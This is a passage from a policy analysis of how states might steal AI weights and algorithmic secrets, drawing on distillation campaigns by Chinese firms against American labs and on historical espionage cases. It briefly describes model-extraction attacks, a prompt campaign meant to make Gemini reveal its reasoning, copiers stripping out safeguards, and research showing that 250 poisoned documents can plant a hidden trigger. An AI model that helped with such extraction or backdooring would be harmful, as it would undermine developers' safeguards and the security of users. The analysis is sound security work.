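If he and Gundlach's team are right about scale, the same secret is worth more to China than to a state with a hundredth of its computing power. A method that saves a lot at the frontier might save the smaller state very little, and weights would be more valuable to it. For a state with large clusters, such secrets are also hard to replace. Researchers can't use small experiments to check a method that works only at scale, and Ho quotes OpenAI's Alex Paino as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't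 look good at large scale". A lab that has run the large experiments knows which methods work at scale, and a thief who learns the results doesn't have to repeat the failed experiments.

Algorithmic secrets can't fully make up for a shortage of chips. According to *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026), greater training compute explains 80 to 90 per cent of the performance differences at the frontier on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge and reasoning. Below the frontier, proprietary techniques and shared progress substantially reduce the computing power needed to reach a given level. Stolen methods may therefore be most useful to a state that wants a good model but has limited computing power. To build the best model in the world, it would probably need a frontier lab's computing power too.

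### How fast methods improve

Researchers usually express algorithmic progress as the factor by which the computing needed for a given capability falls each year. Published estimates range from about 3 to 60.

The estimate of 3 comes from a 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues on the pretraining of language models. RAND uses it, expressed as a halving every eight months. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* cites two similar figures: a guess of about 4 by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and an estimate of around 3 by Gundlach and colleagues in a separate paper.

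*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) places models and benchmarks on a single scale, much as the Epoch Capabilities Index does. Its main method gives about 6, and two alternatives give 10 and 20.

The highest figures are in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). For each of a series of capability levels, Scher fitted a line through the models that had reached it with less computing than any before. The median slope is a 16-fold reduction in computing per year, and a weighted average is about 60-fold. Scher expects the true figure to be 20-fold, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 200.

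The table's last column shows how long ordinary progress takes to halve the computing needed, as lab A's secret did in the example.

| What the estimate covers | Fall in computing needed per year | Months to halve it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pretraining, 2012 to 2023 | 3 times | 7.6 |
| Mostly pretraining, on a combined benchmark scale | 6 times | 4.6 |
| Catching up with earlier models, 2023 to 2025, median | 16 times | 3.0 |
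| The same, weighted average | 60 times | 2.0 |

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Scher measures catch-up, which is how fast developers find ways to reach an existing capability with less computing. Frontier progress, the rate at which better methods improve the best models, may be slower. Developers who are catching up know that the goal is possible, and they can train on the leading model's answers. This technique, called distillation, can save a lot of computing. Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, a small early language model that kept 97 per cent of its teacher model's capabilities with 3 per cent of the training computing. He adds that distillation doesn't take a developer past what the teacher model could already do.

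The 2024 estimate also leaves out post-training, which has since become far more important. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* attributes 18 months of OpenAI's gains to post-training alone, all on the same base model, GPT-4o. A measure of pretraining would not have captured those gains.

Statistical problems add to the disagreement. Parker Whitfill explains in *Selection bias in observational estimates of algorithmic progress* that estimates come out too low if the developers with the best algorithms also use the most computing, and too high if they use the least. Ho accepts that this could be a serious flaw in his own work, and that true growth is perhaps nine times slower than one of his papers found. Scher's slopes also vary widely between capability levels, from about 2 to nearly 30,000 times a year. One reader of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per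 Year* suspected that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, had produced the high figures. When Scher removed them, the average fell to 44 but the median stayed at 16. The reader withdrew the claim but still thought the method overestimated progress, because developers increasingly tune their models to benchmarks. Even so, the reader forecast a fall of almost 13 times for the following year.

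The evidence for catch-up rates well above 3 is therefore fairly good, though nobody knows the exact number. Ho's best guess for all training is 10, with a range of 2 to 50. The catch-up rate matters more to a thief than the frontier rate because it determines how soon developers with no stolen secrets reach the same point. By the table's figures, a secret that halves the computing needed equals two to eight months of ordinary progress. The thief keeps that advantage for longer if the public improvements come from other methods and can be added to the stolen one, but loses it if they replace or include the stolen method.

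These measurements also count better data as algorithmic progress. In Patel and Han's experiments, six years of better data cut the computing needed by a factor of 12.0, compared with 3.7 for better model recipes. They caution that data quality may matter less for large models and that new recipes often make large runs possible without making small ones more efficient. But if data is as important at the frontier, a few sentences about a lab's methods would help a thief less than it seems, because the thief would also need the data or enough of the filtering process to recreate it. A training dataset is also much larger than a description of a method, which makes it harder to steal.

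### What weights reveal, and what they can replace

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that access to weights can reveal some of the innovations behind a model. A thief can learn much of the architecture from the file, such as whether the model is a mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the weights for each piece of text. The thief is unlikely to learn how the lab chose its data, in what order it trained on that data, or which experiments failed. If Patel and Han's results hold for larger models, the secrets that weights leave hidden account for more of the progress than the ones they reveal.

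The thief can also benefit from the lab's methods without learning them, by using the stolen model to generate training data for a smaller or cheaper model. Because the thief would be running the stolen model, the developer could not limit the number of queries or cut off access. Training on this data replaces the secrets only up to the level of the stolen model. To go further, the thief would have to steal or discover new methods.

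A stolen model might help a state's researchers discover more efficient methods themselves. Suppose they would normally cut the computing they need to a third in a year, and the stolen model doubles their speed. If the model is seven months ahead of the state's fallback and takes half a month to set up, they get 6.5 months of faster progress. Their methods end up about 1.8 times as efficient as they would otherwise have been, which is nearly as good as stealing a secret worth a factor of 2. If they would normally cut computing to a sixth in a year, the gain would be about 2.6 times. With a four-month lead, the gains would be 1.4 times at the slower pace and 1.7 times at the faster one. The doubling is an assumption, and the fallback may also speed up research, in which case the stolen model adds only the difference.

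Research on data may suit this approach. Patel and Han report Ryan Greenblatt's suggestion that automated researchers could reproduce many past improvements in training data simply by training models on different data and comparing the results. But these tests need chips, and if many methods show a benefit only in large runs, more ideas from a stolen model won't help a state that lacks the chips to test them. Such a state would gain more from the lab's experimental results.

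For this purpose, one lab's weights can stand in for another's if both models are good enough at research. They can even stand in for some of the labs' secrets. The exception is a secret about how to use a particular model. For example, knowing the harness features that raised GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 is probably most useful to someone who has Astra's weights. So a state that has stolen a lab's model has a reason to return to that lab for its inference secrets, while it is interested in training methods from every lab.

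### Known thefts

There is more public evidence for the theft of algorithmic secrets than for the theft of frontier weights. In 2023 an attacker got into OpenAI's internal communication channels and took proprietary information about how the company develops its technology. Toner, a member of OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023, counts this as a theft of algorithmic secrets but doesn't connect the attacker to any state.

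The second case concerns chips. In January 2026 Linwei Ding, a Chinese national and former Google employee, became the first person convicted on AI-related charges under the American Economic Espionage Act. While at Google in 2022 and 2023, he systematically copied large amounts of confidential information, much of it about the company's own AI chips. Chip designs fall outside RAND's definition of an algorithmic insight. Toner adds that they are of limited use to a thief without access to the most advanced chip factories, nearly all of which belong to the Taiwanese company TSMC.

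In April 2026 hackers also took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to several leading American labs. Toner thinks much of the data could probably help train advanced models. Such a supplier may hold material from more than one lab, so a single breach could give a thief some of what would otherwise take several breaches to get.

### Aschenbrenner's forecast

In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* that algorithmic secrets needed protection sooner than weights. He thought stealing GPT-4's weights without the training recipe would do little for China, but that the labs were already developing the methods that would lead to AI as capable as people. He expected American labs to be years ahead by default, with secrets that gave them the equivalent of 10 to 100 times more computing power. Without better security,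 he predicted, the labs would leak key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months.

That period ended in 2026, and no public evidence confirms a leak on that scale. The lack of evidence counts only slightly against him, since states' successful thefts often stay hidden. He quoted the investor Marc Andreessen, who assumed that China was already downloading the American labs' research and code every night. If Andreessen was right, China's remaining lag must come from something other than secrets, such as a shortage of chips. A lag of about six and a half months is consistent with undetected theft, but also with capable Chinese researchers working independently.

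Reasoning models provide a better test. Aschenbrenner expected the next major advance to involve reinforcement learning, and OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, later that year. Epoch AI lists an estimate that early reasoning models improved results on some benchmarks as much as a roughly tenfold increase in training compute would have, which is about the low end of his range. But DeepSeek came close to o1 within months. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues credit its success at least partly to algorithmic innovations, including distillation from reasoning models, and Toner warns against assuming that Chinese advances rest on theft alone. Aschenbrenner seems to have predicted the value of a breakthrough roughly correctly but overestimated how long secrecy would protect it.

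DeepSeek also needed a lot of hardware to use the idea. It reported spending $5.6 million on the final training run of its V3 model, but that figure left out earlier research and experiments. Analysts put its total spending on hardware at well over $500 million. A state without comparable resources could have learned how o1 worked and still been unable to build a rival.

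## What copying campaigns against several labs show

American agencies accuse six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, of training their models on the answers of several American labs' models. There is no public record of weight theft, so these distillation campaigns are the closest available evidence of how someone who wants frontier capabilities chooses between labs. All six companies are accused of copying from Anthropic's models, but only two are accused of copying from all four labs involved. However, getting a model's answers costs so little that a company may copy from a lab whose weights would hardly be worth stealing.

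### Who copied from whom

The most detailed account is *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, a joint advisory from the NSA, the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI (AA26-251A, 8 September 2026). The agencies accuse six China-based companies of extracting billions of tokens over millions of exchanges since at least late 2024, and think the Chinese government probably knew. Meta, the fifth lab that Khanna wrote to, isn't listed among the targets.

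| Company | Dates given | American models named | Skills sought |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek | Late 2024 to mid-2025 | Claude 3.7, Sonnet 4 and 4.5, Opus 4.1; five GPT models up to GPT-5; Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash; Grok 4 | Legal work, writing, question answering, agentic functions |
| Moonshot | From mid-2025 | Claude models up to Fable 5; GPT-3 to GPT-5 Pro; Gemini 2.5 models; Grok Code Fast-1 | Software engineering, mathematics |
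| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Claude 4 models; GPT-5 | Software engineering, customer service, image and character creation |
| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Claude Code, Sonnet 4 and Opus; Gemini 1, 2.5 Pro and 3 Pro | Step-by-step reasoning, software engineering |
| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5, Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5; GPT-5 Mini to GPT-5.2 | Coding, agentic functions |
| Z.AI | By mid-2026 | Claude Opus 4.8; GPT-5.5 | Step-by-step reasoning |

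Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) provides the details for Z.AI. All six companies used Claude, five used GPT, three used Gemini and two used Grok.

The dates for DeepSeek can't be right as written. According to the agencies, it copied from these models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. But DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, before most of the models on the list existed. Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September, after the stated period ended. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* repeats the list without noting this. The agencies may have meant later versions of V3 and R1, and the copying may have continued into the autumn. MiniMax's entry has a similar problem, because its M2 model came out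 in October 2025 and Gemini 3 Pro in November. These mistakes make the advisory an unreliable guide to which American model helped train which Chinese one, though they aren't evidence that the copying didn't happen.

### What the labs reported

Anthropic had published its own figures seven months earlier. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three of the six companies.

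MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges with Claude, about four fifths of the total. It sought Claude's skills in agentic coding and using software tools. Moonshot's 3.4 million exchanges covered those skills as well as data analysis, computer vision and operating a computer. DeepSeek had only about 150,000 exchanges, but its requests were more unusual. It asked for reasoning on many kinds of task and had Claude grade answers against a marking scheme, which gives a developer the scores it needs for reinforcement learning. It also asked for safe alternatives to politically sensitive questions, which Anthropic thinks DeepSeek used to train its models to avoid censored topics.

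Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's copying campaign, and within 24 hours MiniMax had redirected nearly half its traffic to it. This is the clearest published example of a copier changing targets, though both targets were Anthropic models. MiniMax evidently preferred the newest model. A state that had spent months preparing to steal one set of weights couldn't switch targets so easily.

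The number of messages grew quickly. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* reports that by September Anthropic had counted more than 180 million messages from five Chinese firms over five months. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military researchers and tech giants caught using Claude* reports 151 million from Alibaba alone, so Alibaba may account for most of the growth.

In a letter of 12 February 2026 to the House select committee on China, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on the work of OpenAI and other American frontier labs, Seetharaman and Arámburo reported for Reuters. OpenAI also said it had found new, disguised methods of getting round its defences, according to the Taipei Times (2026). The letter supports the claim that DeepSeek was copying from several labs, though OpenAI would have seen its own traffic much more clearly than its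 rivals'.

On the same day, Google described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that tried to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning. The range of questions suggested that the attackers wanted to reproduce this reasoning in languages other than English. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) attributes such attempts to private firms and researchers around the world, not just in China. Google also saw no direct attacks on frontier models in 2025 by the state hacking groups it tracks. By September 2026, however, it was reporting that Chinese groups had targeted proprietary AI research and models.

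### Complements or a cheap hedge

Companies might copy from several labs because the labs' models complement one another. The American agencies favour this explanation, saying the companies try to distil the best capabilities of each frontier model. Some of the evidence fits. Moonshot's list includes Google's Nano Banana, which generates images, something Claude models don't do. The campaign Google described targeted reasoning in other languages, while MiniMax and Moonshot mainly wanted coding and agentic skills from Claude.

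But the advisory lists the skills each company wanted without matching each skill to a lab. Moonshot may have learned mathematics from GPT and software engineering from Claude, or it may have learned both skills from both models. Only the first case would show that the two labs' models had complementary strengths.

Copying from a second lab could also be a hedge against losing access to the first. Labs close suspicious accounts, and Help Net Security describes how copiers run systems that send each request wherever access is available. Moonshot's list suggests it was not very selective. CyberScoop counts 18 American models on it, although Nano Banana and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image are the same model. The list includes the long-obsolete GPT-3, several small, cheap models, and gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI gives away. Moonshot may have used some of these for simple jobs such as sorting data,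 but it can't have chosen all of them as the best models to copy.

Neither explanation accounts for the four companies that used models from only two labs. If each lab's models added a lot, or if they added little but hedging took almost no extra money or effort, more companies might have used models from all four labs. The agencies may have missed some of the copying, or models from two labs may have been enough for these companies.

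Under the value test, an attacker who buys access to a second lab's model may not find that model's weights worth stealing. In the fictional example, stealing lab B's weights is worth attempting only if they would add more than 33 to what the attacker already has. If buying access to B's answers costs 1 and always works, the answers need only add more than 1. Moonshot's use of Grok alongside Claude is therefore evidence that Grok was worth a small fee, but not that anyone would mount an expensive operation to steal Grok's weights after obtaining Claude's.

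Claude's popularity is more informative. OpenAI made six of the seven models that set records on Epoch's index between August 2025 and April 2026, yet all six companies used Claude, and the advisory lists no GPT model for MiniMax. The companies seem to have chosen models for coding and agentic work, at which Claude was relatively strong, instead of simply copying the model that led general rankings. A state that wanted weights for a particular job might choose the same way. But Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures on distillation, and if the agencies relied partly on its records, the advisory would overstate Claude's popularity.

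### Why thieves might choose differently

The copiers are companies with products to sell. Alibaba wanted help with customer service and DeepSeek with legal work, which are unlikely to be an intelligence service's first priorities. States can still benefit from the copying. The Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* reviews dozens of Chinese papers from 2024 to 2026 and finds military and public security uses for models built partly by distillation. But this doesn't mean the military chose which labs to copy. The agencies claim only that the government probably knew about the campaigns, not that it directed them.

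A company can also query both Claude and GPT and put the answers into one training set. A thief who steals the weights of both has two separate models, and could train a third on their answers, but that takes chips and time that just using a stolen model doesn't require.

Anthropic's recent countermeasures could provide a better test of whether distillers switch to other labs. Anthropic improved its detection, closed a loophole that exposed Claude's working and began charging for suspicious requests even when Claude refuses them. Hindustan Times reports that these measures have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent. If the same companies then sent more requests to OpenAI or Google, this would show that they regarded those labs' models as usable substitutes. Nobody appears to have published the figures. Even if the companies did move, switching is easy, so it would be weak evidence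 of how far a state would go to steal another lab's weights.

### How much of China's progress comes from copying

The NSA, CISA and FBI infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is "the core" of the six companies' development strategy. Scale and sophistication show how much effort went into copying, but not how much worse the Chinese models would have been without it.

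Training on a small amount of another model's output can have a large effect. Hindustan Times reports that a small DeepSeek model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 per cent after training on 800,000 examples from the company's most powerful model. MiniMax had about sixteen times as many exchanges with Claude, 13 million in all. However, bringing a small model closer to a larger one is easier than matching the frontier, so the comparison shows only that MiniMax had enough data for copying to matter.

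Toner doubts that distillation is the main factor in Chinese progress. *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (2026) makes a similar but more technical case. It argues that frontier models' answers are very useful for giving a new model its first reasoning skills, especially when added early in training, but that losing them wouldn't severely hamper Chinese labs. The essay also notes that Western labs pay human experts to solve problems and write down their reasoning, and describes this as distillation from people.

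Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington estimates that without distillation, the gap between Chinese and American models could almost double. Hindustan Times puts the present gap at three to six months. If Khan is right, copying does a lot to keep Chinese models up to date, but Chinese companies would still be building models less than a year behind the frontier without it. That is hard to reconcile with the agencies' claim that copying is the core of what these companies do.

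Release dates also count against the agencies' stronger wording. The agencies say Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Fable 5 came out in June 2026 and government evaluators were testing Kimi K3 in July, so Moonshot had less than two months to collect the data and train on it. The data could have improved the later stages of training, but most of the work on a model that size must have come earlier. But Moonshot had already been copying from older American models for a year, and the advisory doesn't separate what those models contributed from what Fable 5 did.

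Z.AI's copying didn't produce a model as capable as the ones it copied, at least at first. By about the time it released GLM-5.2, Z.AI had copied from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, but CAISI judged GLM-5.2 only about as capable as the older GPT-5.2. This is limited evidence, since Z.AI may have saved most of the copied data for a later model.

The Chinese government rejects the accusation of theft more clearly than it denies the copying. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters investigation, reports that American officials raised the matter at meetings in Chengdu in July 2026. Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard way to develop AI and said they were open to acting in cases of intellectual property theft, but they made no concrete commitments. Reuters also reviewed more than 300 documents, including Chinese papers, patents and recruitment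 notices, and found that firms and universities were using American models to produce training data for Qwen and other systems. The practice is well documented, but the documents don't show how much it contributed to the best Chinese models.

The accusers have interests of their own. Anthropic supports tighter controls on chip exports and argues that Chinese labs' rapid progress doesn't show that the controls have failed, because much of that progress depends on copying. This gives it a reason to give a high estimate of how much copying contributed. Its counts of accounts and messages don't depend on that argument, though outsiders can't check the counts.

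### How copying changes the value of theft

Distillation improves the fallback model, which reduces but doesn't eliminate what a thief gains from stolen weights. In an April 2026 memo, Michael Kratsios, head of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said that copying gives foreign companies AI capabilities at a fraction of the cost, but that the copies don't match the original's full performance. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) adds that he warned of copiers stripping out safeguards. For a state that wants a model without refusals, a copy may therefore be a better fallback than its benchmark scores suggest.

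Copying also improves some skills more than others. A company with access to Claude can train on code that Claude writes, but not on answers that Claude refuses to give, which may partly explain Kimi K3's weakness at offensive cyber tasks. A company also can't distil an unreleased model unless it finds a way to query it. Distillation therefore lowers the value of theft more for ordinary work than for the dangerous or unreleased capabilities that a state would have the strongest reasons to steal.

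If a fallback depends on copying, its progress also depends on how fast the leading labs advance. Hindustan Times compares Chinese labs to a water-skier behind a speedboat, who can go faster than the boat for a while but never overtakes it. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* reports that ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, banned the company's AI division from distilling other companies' models, apparently because he thought copying Claude could keep narrowing the gap but would make it hard to get ahead. If the American labs slowed down, companies that rely on copying would probably slow down too some months later, so the lead over the fallback would shrink less than if Chinese progress were independent.

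Successful defences against copying would make theft more valuable. Suppose that free models are four months behind the leader and that, without distillation, the gap would double to eight months, slightly more than Khan expects. With half a month for setup, stealing the leader's weights would then give a thief an advantage of 7.5 months instead of 3.5. The degree of substitution for a lab three months behind the leader would rise from 0.14 to 0.60, which is enough to make an attacker switch to that lab if its chance of success at the leading lab halves.

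The change wouldn't happen at once, because existing free models would stay as good as they are, and it might not happen at all. Anthropic itself says its measures may not work for long, and Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, doubts that the American government's plans will worry Chinese labs much.

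## Attackers who want any frontier model and attackers assigned one company

The Chinese companies that copied American models could use whichever models suited them. An intelligence unit has less freedom, because its orders determine what counts as success. If it is ordered to steal any frontier model, it may switch to another lab when its first target is better secured. If it is ordered to steal something that only one company has, a rival's weights are no use, however good they are. Nobody outside governments knows how common each kind of order is. Court and official records of older industrial espionage contain both kinds, sometimes in the same officer's work.

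### Three kinds of assignment

An *open assignment* calls for any frontier model. A *skill assignment* calls for a model that can do a particular job, whoever owns it. A *company assignment* calls for something that belongs to one named company.

| Assignment | Example | What the unit can do when a lab improves its security |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Open | Get a model better than the ones we can download | Try any other lab whose model passes the value test |
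| Skill | Get a model that can break into well-protected networks | Try another lab, if one has a model with the skill |
| Company | Find out how good Anthropic's unreleased model is | Keep trying, or look for someone else who holds the company's material |

The wording of an order can be misleading. Planners may name OpenAI only because it led the rankings when they wrote the order, and they might be just as happy with an equally good model from Anthropic. Such an order is really an open assignment. A skill assignment, by contrast, ties the unit to one company for as long as only that company has the skill. For example, a foreign planner who relied on AISI's results from its hardened cyber range would have had to choose OpenAI until another lab's model did as well. The test for any order is whether the people who will use the model would accept a rival's.

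### Why a state might want one lab in particular

Andrew Lohn leads a team that studies AI and cybersecurity at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. In April 2026, he told a congressional commission that China had few reasons to steal AI until models began to give a tactical advantage, especially in cybersecurity (*Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*). Two of the reasons he gave apply to particular companies.

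AI companies hold a backlog of thousands of newly discovered software flaws. Anthropic reportedly hadn't published its full list because the number of flaws had overwhelmed the company. A state that stole such a list could use the flaws without the model or any chips. Another lab's list would often work as well, since a popular program has the same flaws whoever finds them. But a foreign intelligence service would need Anthropic's list to learn which flaws Anthropic knows about. A service that had been secretly using some of them would want to know which ones were about to be fixed.

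The backlog of software flaws is probably less valuable to a state than it was in April, because free models such as GLM-5.3 have since become much better at finding flaws, and a state can now find more of them itself. The backlog would still save it time searching. It would also keep some of its value after software companies had written fixes because, as Lohn points out, many organisations are slow to install them.

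His other reason is that China, curious about Mythos but unable to try the withheld model, would have to steal it to find out what it could do. This argument was stronger in April. British and American evaluators have since published test results for Mythos, so a state can estimate its abilities without stealing anything. The state can't learn from those results how Mythos would perform against its own networks, and a similar model's weights wouldn't settle that either. But it might learn a good deal from Anthropic's internal test reports, so Lohn's argument is a better reason to spy on the company than to steal the weights.

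A state may also want the exact model it expects to face. If American agencies used Claude to guard their networks, a foreign service with a private copy could study what the model detects and what it misses. A better model from Google would not help with that. No public source shows a state pursuing a model for this reason, but there is a Soviet precedent with fighter aircraft. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985) describes how Soviet engineers based new radars of their own on documents about the American F-18's radar, and by their own estimate saved about five years. Documents on another advanced fighter might have served nearly as well for that purpose, but not for specifying countermeasures against the F-18, which the documents also helped them do.

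Chinese officials also have a reason to be wary of using a stolen American model for their own work. Lohn mentions research in which 250 documents were enough to plant a hidden trigger in a model, and thinks Beijing worries that foreign developers could activate such triggers in their models. This risk lowers the value of stolen weights under an open or skill assignment, but it hardly matters to a service that only wants to study the model its opponents use.

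A lab's government customers are another possible motive. A foreign service may want to know what the American military uses a model for, which it could not learn from another company's weights. It might not learn much from the lab's own weights either, since the answers are in contracts, correspondence and records of use. The Ukrainian outlet РБК-Україна's *Шпигуни під маскою Anthropic* reports that in February 2026 a China-aligned group posed as an Anthropic executive and asked a think-tank analyst for comments on Claude's military integration. Proofpoint, the security firm that investigated, found no confirmed breach and believes the group was after analysis of military AI, among other things. The email's subject is weaker evidence of motive than it looks, because the hackers may have chosen it only because they thought the analyst would reply. They also wrote to outside experts, not to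 the lab.

The last motive is to obtain a lab's algorithmic secrets. A state that has stolen one company's secrets may still want another's, because methods can be combined. An attacker told to get the results of OpenAI's failed experiments, for instance, is necessarily assigned to that company.

Of these motives, only the wish to study an opponent's model strictly requires a particular lab's weights. Attackers assigned to one company may therefore direct much of their effort at its documents, messages and staff. Better protection for the weights would not stop that effort or move it elsewhere.

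### Soviet collection lists

The best public description of how a state turns its needs into targets is the Pentagon's 1985 report on Soviet collection. The report doesn't name its authors, but the Los Angeles Times' *Allies Subsidize Soviet Buildup* (1985) said that the CIA had directed the study. Robert Gates, then the CIA's deputy director for intelligence, hinted at the same thing in *Letter to (Sanitized) from Robert M. Gates*, where he told a correspondent that the graphics and style might look familiar. The American government says that it and its allies obtained the information directly. The Defense Secretary published the report to warn that the West was subsidising the Soviet military buildup, so he had a reason to make the Soviet collection campaign look large.

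Designers in twelve Soviet defence industries asked for the equipment and documents they needed. The Military Industrial Commission (VPK) approved their requests, set aside money and divided the work among the intelligence services and other bodies. According to the CIA's *Soviet Requirements for Western Technology*, the commission ranked a request by how badly one weapons programme needed the item and by how many programmes could use it. A general-purpose frontier model would rank high on the second test because almost any ministry could use one, while a model with one outstanding skill might rank high only on the first.

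By the early 1980s the commission was issuing more than 3,500 requests a year. Most named firms that had the item, and some also named people. But a named firm wasn't always the only acceptable source. In one request from the late 1970s, three ministries asked for components and programming devices for the memory of a cruise missile's computer, and in principle any firm that had solved the problem could have supplied them. An earlier request was for technical documents on IBM's 370 computers. Soviet engineers were copying the 370's design for their Ryad machines, so another manufacturer's manuals would have been almost worthless.

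The commission didn't just target the biggest companies. General Dynamics was the largest American defence contractor in 1983, but it ranked eighth by the number of times Soviet planners had named it. General Electric, the fourth-largest contractor, ranked first. Du Pont was eightieth by value of contracts but tenth on the Soviet list. Companies that make many different things tend to be named more often, so the count doesn't measure how much the Soviets wanted each firm's best product. Still, it suggests that a lab's revenue or public ranking would be a poor guide to how often foreign planners name it.

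The way the commission measured success probably discouraged units from switching targets. Each year it told the Soviet leadership how many of the ministries' requests had been met, so a service that failed to get IBM's manuals would presumably have earned little credit for getting another company's. About a third of the requests were wholly or partly met each year, and collectors kept pursuing the rest.

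The commission itself, though, could switch a request from one firm's product to another's at the next revision. It issued between 3,000 and 5,000 new, amended or renewed requests a year. This process may have been quick enough for radars. In AI, the median stay at the top of Epoch's index is about seven weeks, so a service that revised its list once a year would often be pursuing a lab that no longer led. An open assignment, for any model above a certain standard, would work better.

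Persistence is also less useful when the target is AI model weights. If a request had a one-in-three chance of success every year, about 70 per cent of requests would succeed within three years. The true figure would be lower, since collectors would fill the easy requests first. A radar design could still be valuable after three years, but weights with a lead of four to seven months over free models would not be, at least for general-purpose work.

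The U.S. Department of Defense took the unfilled requests as a strong sign that Western security and export controls were having an effect. They probably were, but the Soviets may also have asked for more than their officers had time to collect. The report does not cover whether a service that failed at one supplier then tried a competitor, which would be the most useful evidence about displacement.

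### The jet-engine case

Yanjun Xu was an officer of China's Ministry of State Security, the country's main civilian intelligence service. The appeal court's opinion in *United States v. Xu* (Davis, 2024) describes his job as procuring foreign military and commercial aviation technology. Between 2013 and 2018, he and his colleagues invited experts from foreign aviation companies to give talks in China, hoping to get proprietary information from them. Their targets included employees of Honeywell, Boeing, the French company Safran and the British-based Stork Fokker.

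This looks close to an open assignment. Several companies could contribute to the general aim of improving Chinese aviation, and Xu's team seems to have had a good deal of choice. On appeal, Xu argued that prosecutors had bundled separate schemes into one charge. The court disagreed because the indictment described a single overall agreement to steal aviation secrets. That ruling was about how prosecutors may draft a charge, so it doesn't establish what Xu's orders were, but it fits the court's description of his job.

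Xu generally approached people who had connections to China, so his choice of company depended partly on whom he could reach. In terms of the value test, he considered the chance of success as well as the value of what he might obtain. An AI lab whose staff were easier to approach might attract more attention than a rival with a slightly better model.

But Xu, whose job was broad, also had a target that only one company could supply. He tried to get the design of GE Aviation's composite fan module, which no other company in the world had been able to duplicate, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese Government Intelligence Officer Sentenced to 20 Years in Prison*. He could not have gotten an equivalent design from Honeywell or Safran. Prosecutors charged the GE attempt separately.

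The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Zhang Zhang-Gui* (2018), a related indictment, describes a third pattern. Prosecutors allege that people working for the ministry's Jiangsu branch targeted a turbofan engine for airliners that a French manufacturer and an American partner were developing, while a Chinese state-owned company was developing a similar one. The hackers allegedly stole from the French company and several others that made parts for the engine. The companies had information about different parts of the same engine, so their secrets were complements, even though the thefts could look like a thief trying one supplier after another. If one company had improved its security, another's files would not have replaced the ones the hackers could no longer get.

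AI labs differ in this respect because each has a complete model. The jet-engine cases are good evidence that one intelligence service may target companies across a whole industry, but not that an attacker who fails at one company will move to another. Nothing in the public record suggests that Xu turned to GE because he had failed elsewhere. In any case, a jet-engine design is far less useful without factories than a set of model weights is without its developer.

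### Sinovel and AMSC

The Chinese wind-turbine maker Sinovel had a different reason to steal from one company. It bought software and equipment from the American firm AMSC to control the flow of electricity from its turbines to the grid. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Sinovel Corporation and Three Individuals Charged in Wisconsin with Theft* says by March 2011 Sinovel owed AMSC more than $100 million and had agreed to buy over $700 million more in products and services. Sinovel then obtained AMSC's source code through an employee of an AMSC subsidiary. The department's *Chinese Company Sinovel Wind Group Convicted of Theft of Trade Secrets* says Sinovel wanted the technology for both new turbines and turbines already in use.

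Sinovel's turbines already ran on AMSC's technology, so a competitor's code, even if better, would presumably have required expensive changes to the turbines. That code's degree of substitution could have been close to zero regardless of its quality. The Soviet request for IBM manuals followed the same logic. The Sinovel case is a weaker guide than the Soviet one to what a state would do, because Sinovel was a company trying to avoid a bill, and prosecutors didn't claim that the Chinese government had ordered the theft.

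Few states are likely to be tied to an American lab's model in this way. Lohn notes that American AI companies block their services in China and that China blocks them too. Replacing the model in a piece of software is also usually easier than rebuilding a turbine's controls, though the gap between GPT-6 Astra's scores with two harnesses suggests that a poor fit can substantially reduce performance. A state might become tied to a lab after a successful theft. If it spent a year building tools around a stolen Claude model, it would have a reason to steal Anthropic's next model, even if OpenAI was slightly ahead by then.

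### When several services collect at once

Displacement requires an attacker who was leaving the second lab alone, or at least attacking it less. A large state may have been attacking both labs all along. The Soviet commission gave requests to the KGB, the GRU (military intelligence), at least four other Soviet agencies and allied East European services. According to a declassified paper in the National Archives, Soviet officials regarded any acquisition for the commission as an intelligence operation, so even the Academy of Sciences counted as a collector.

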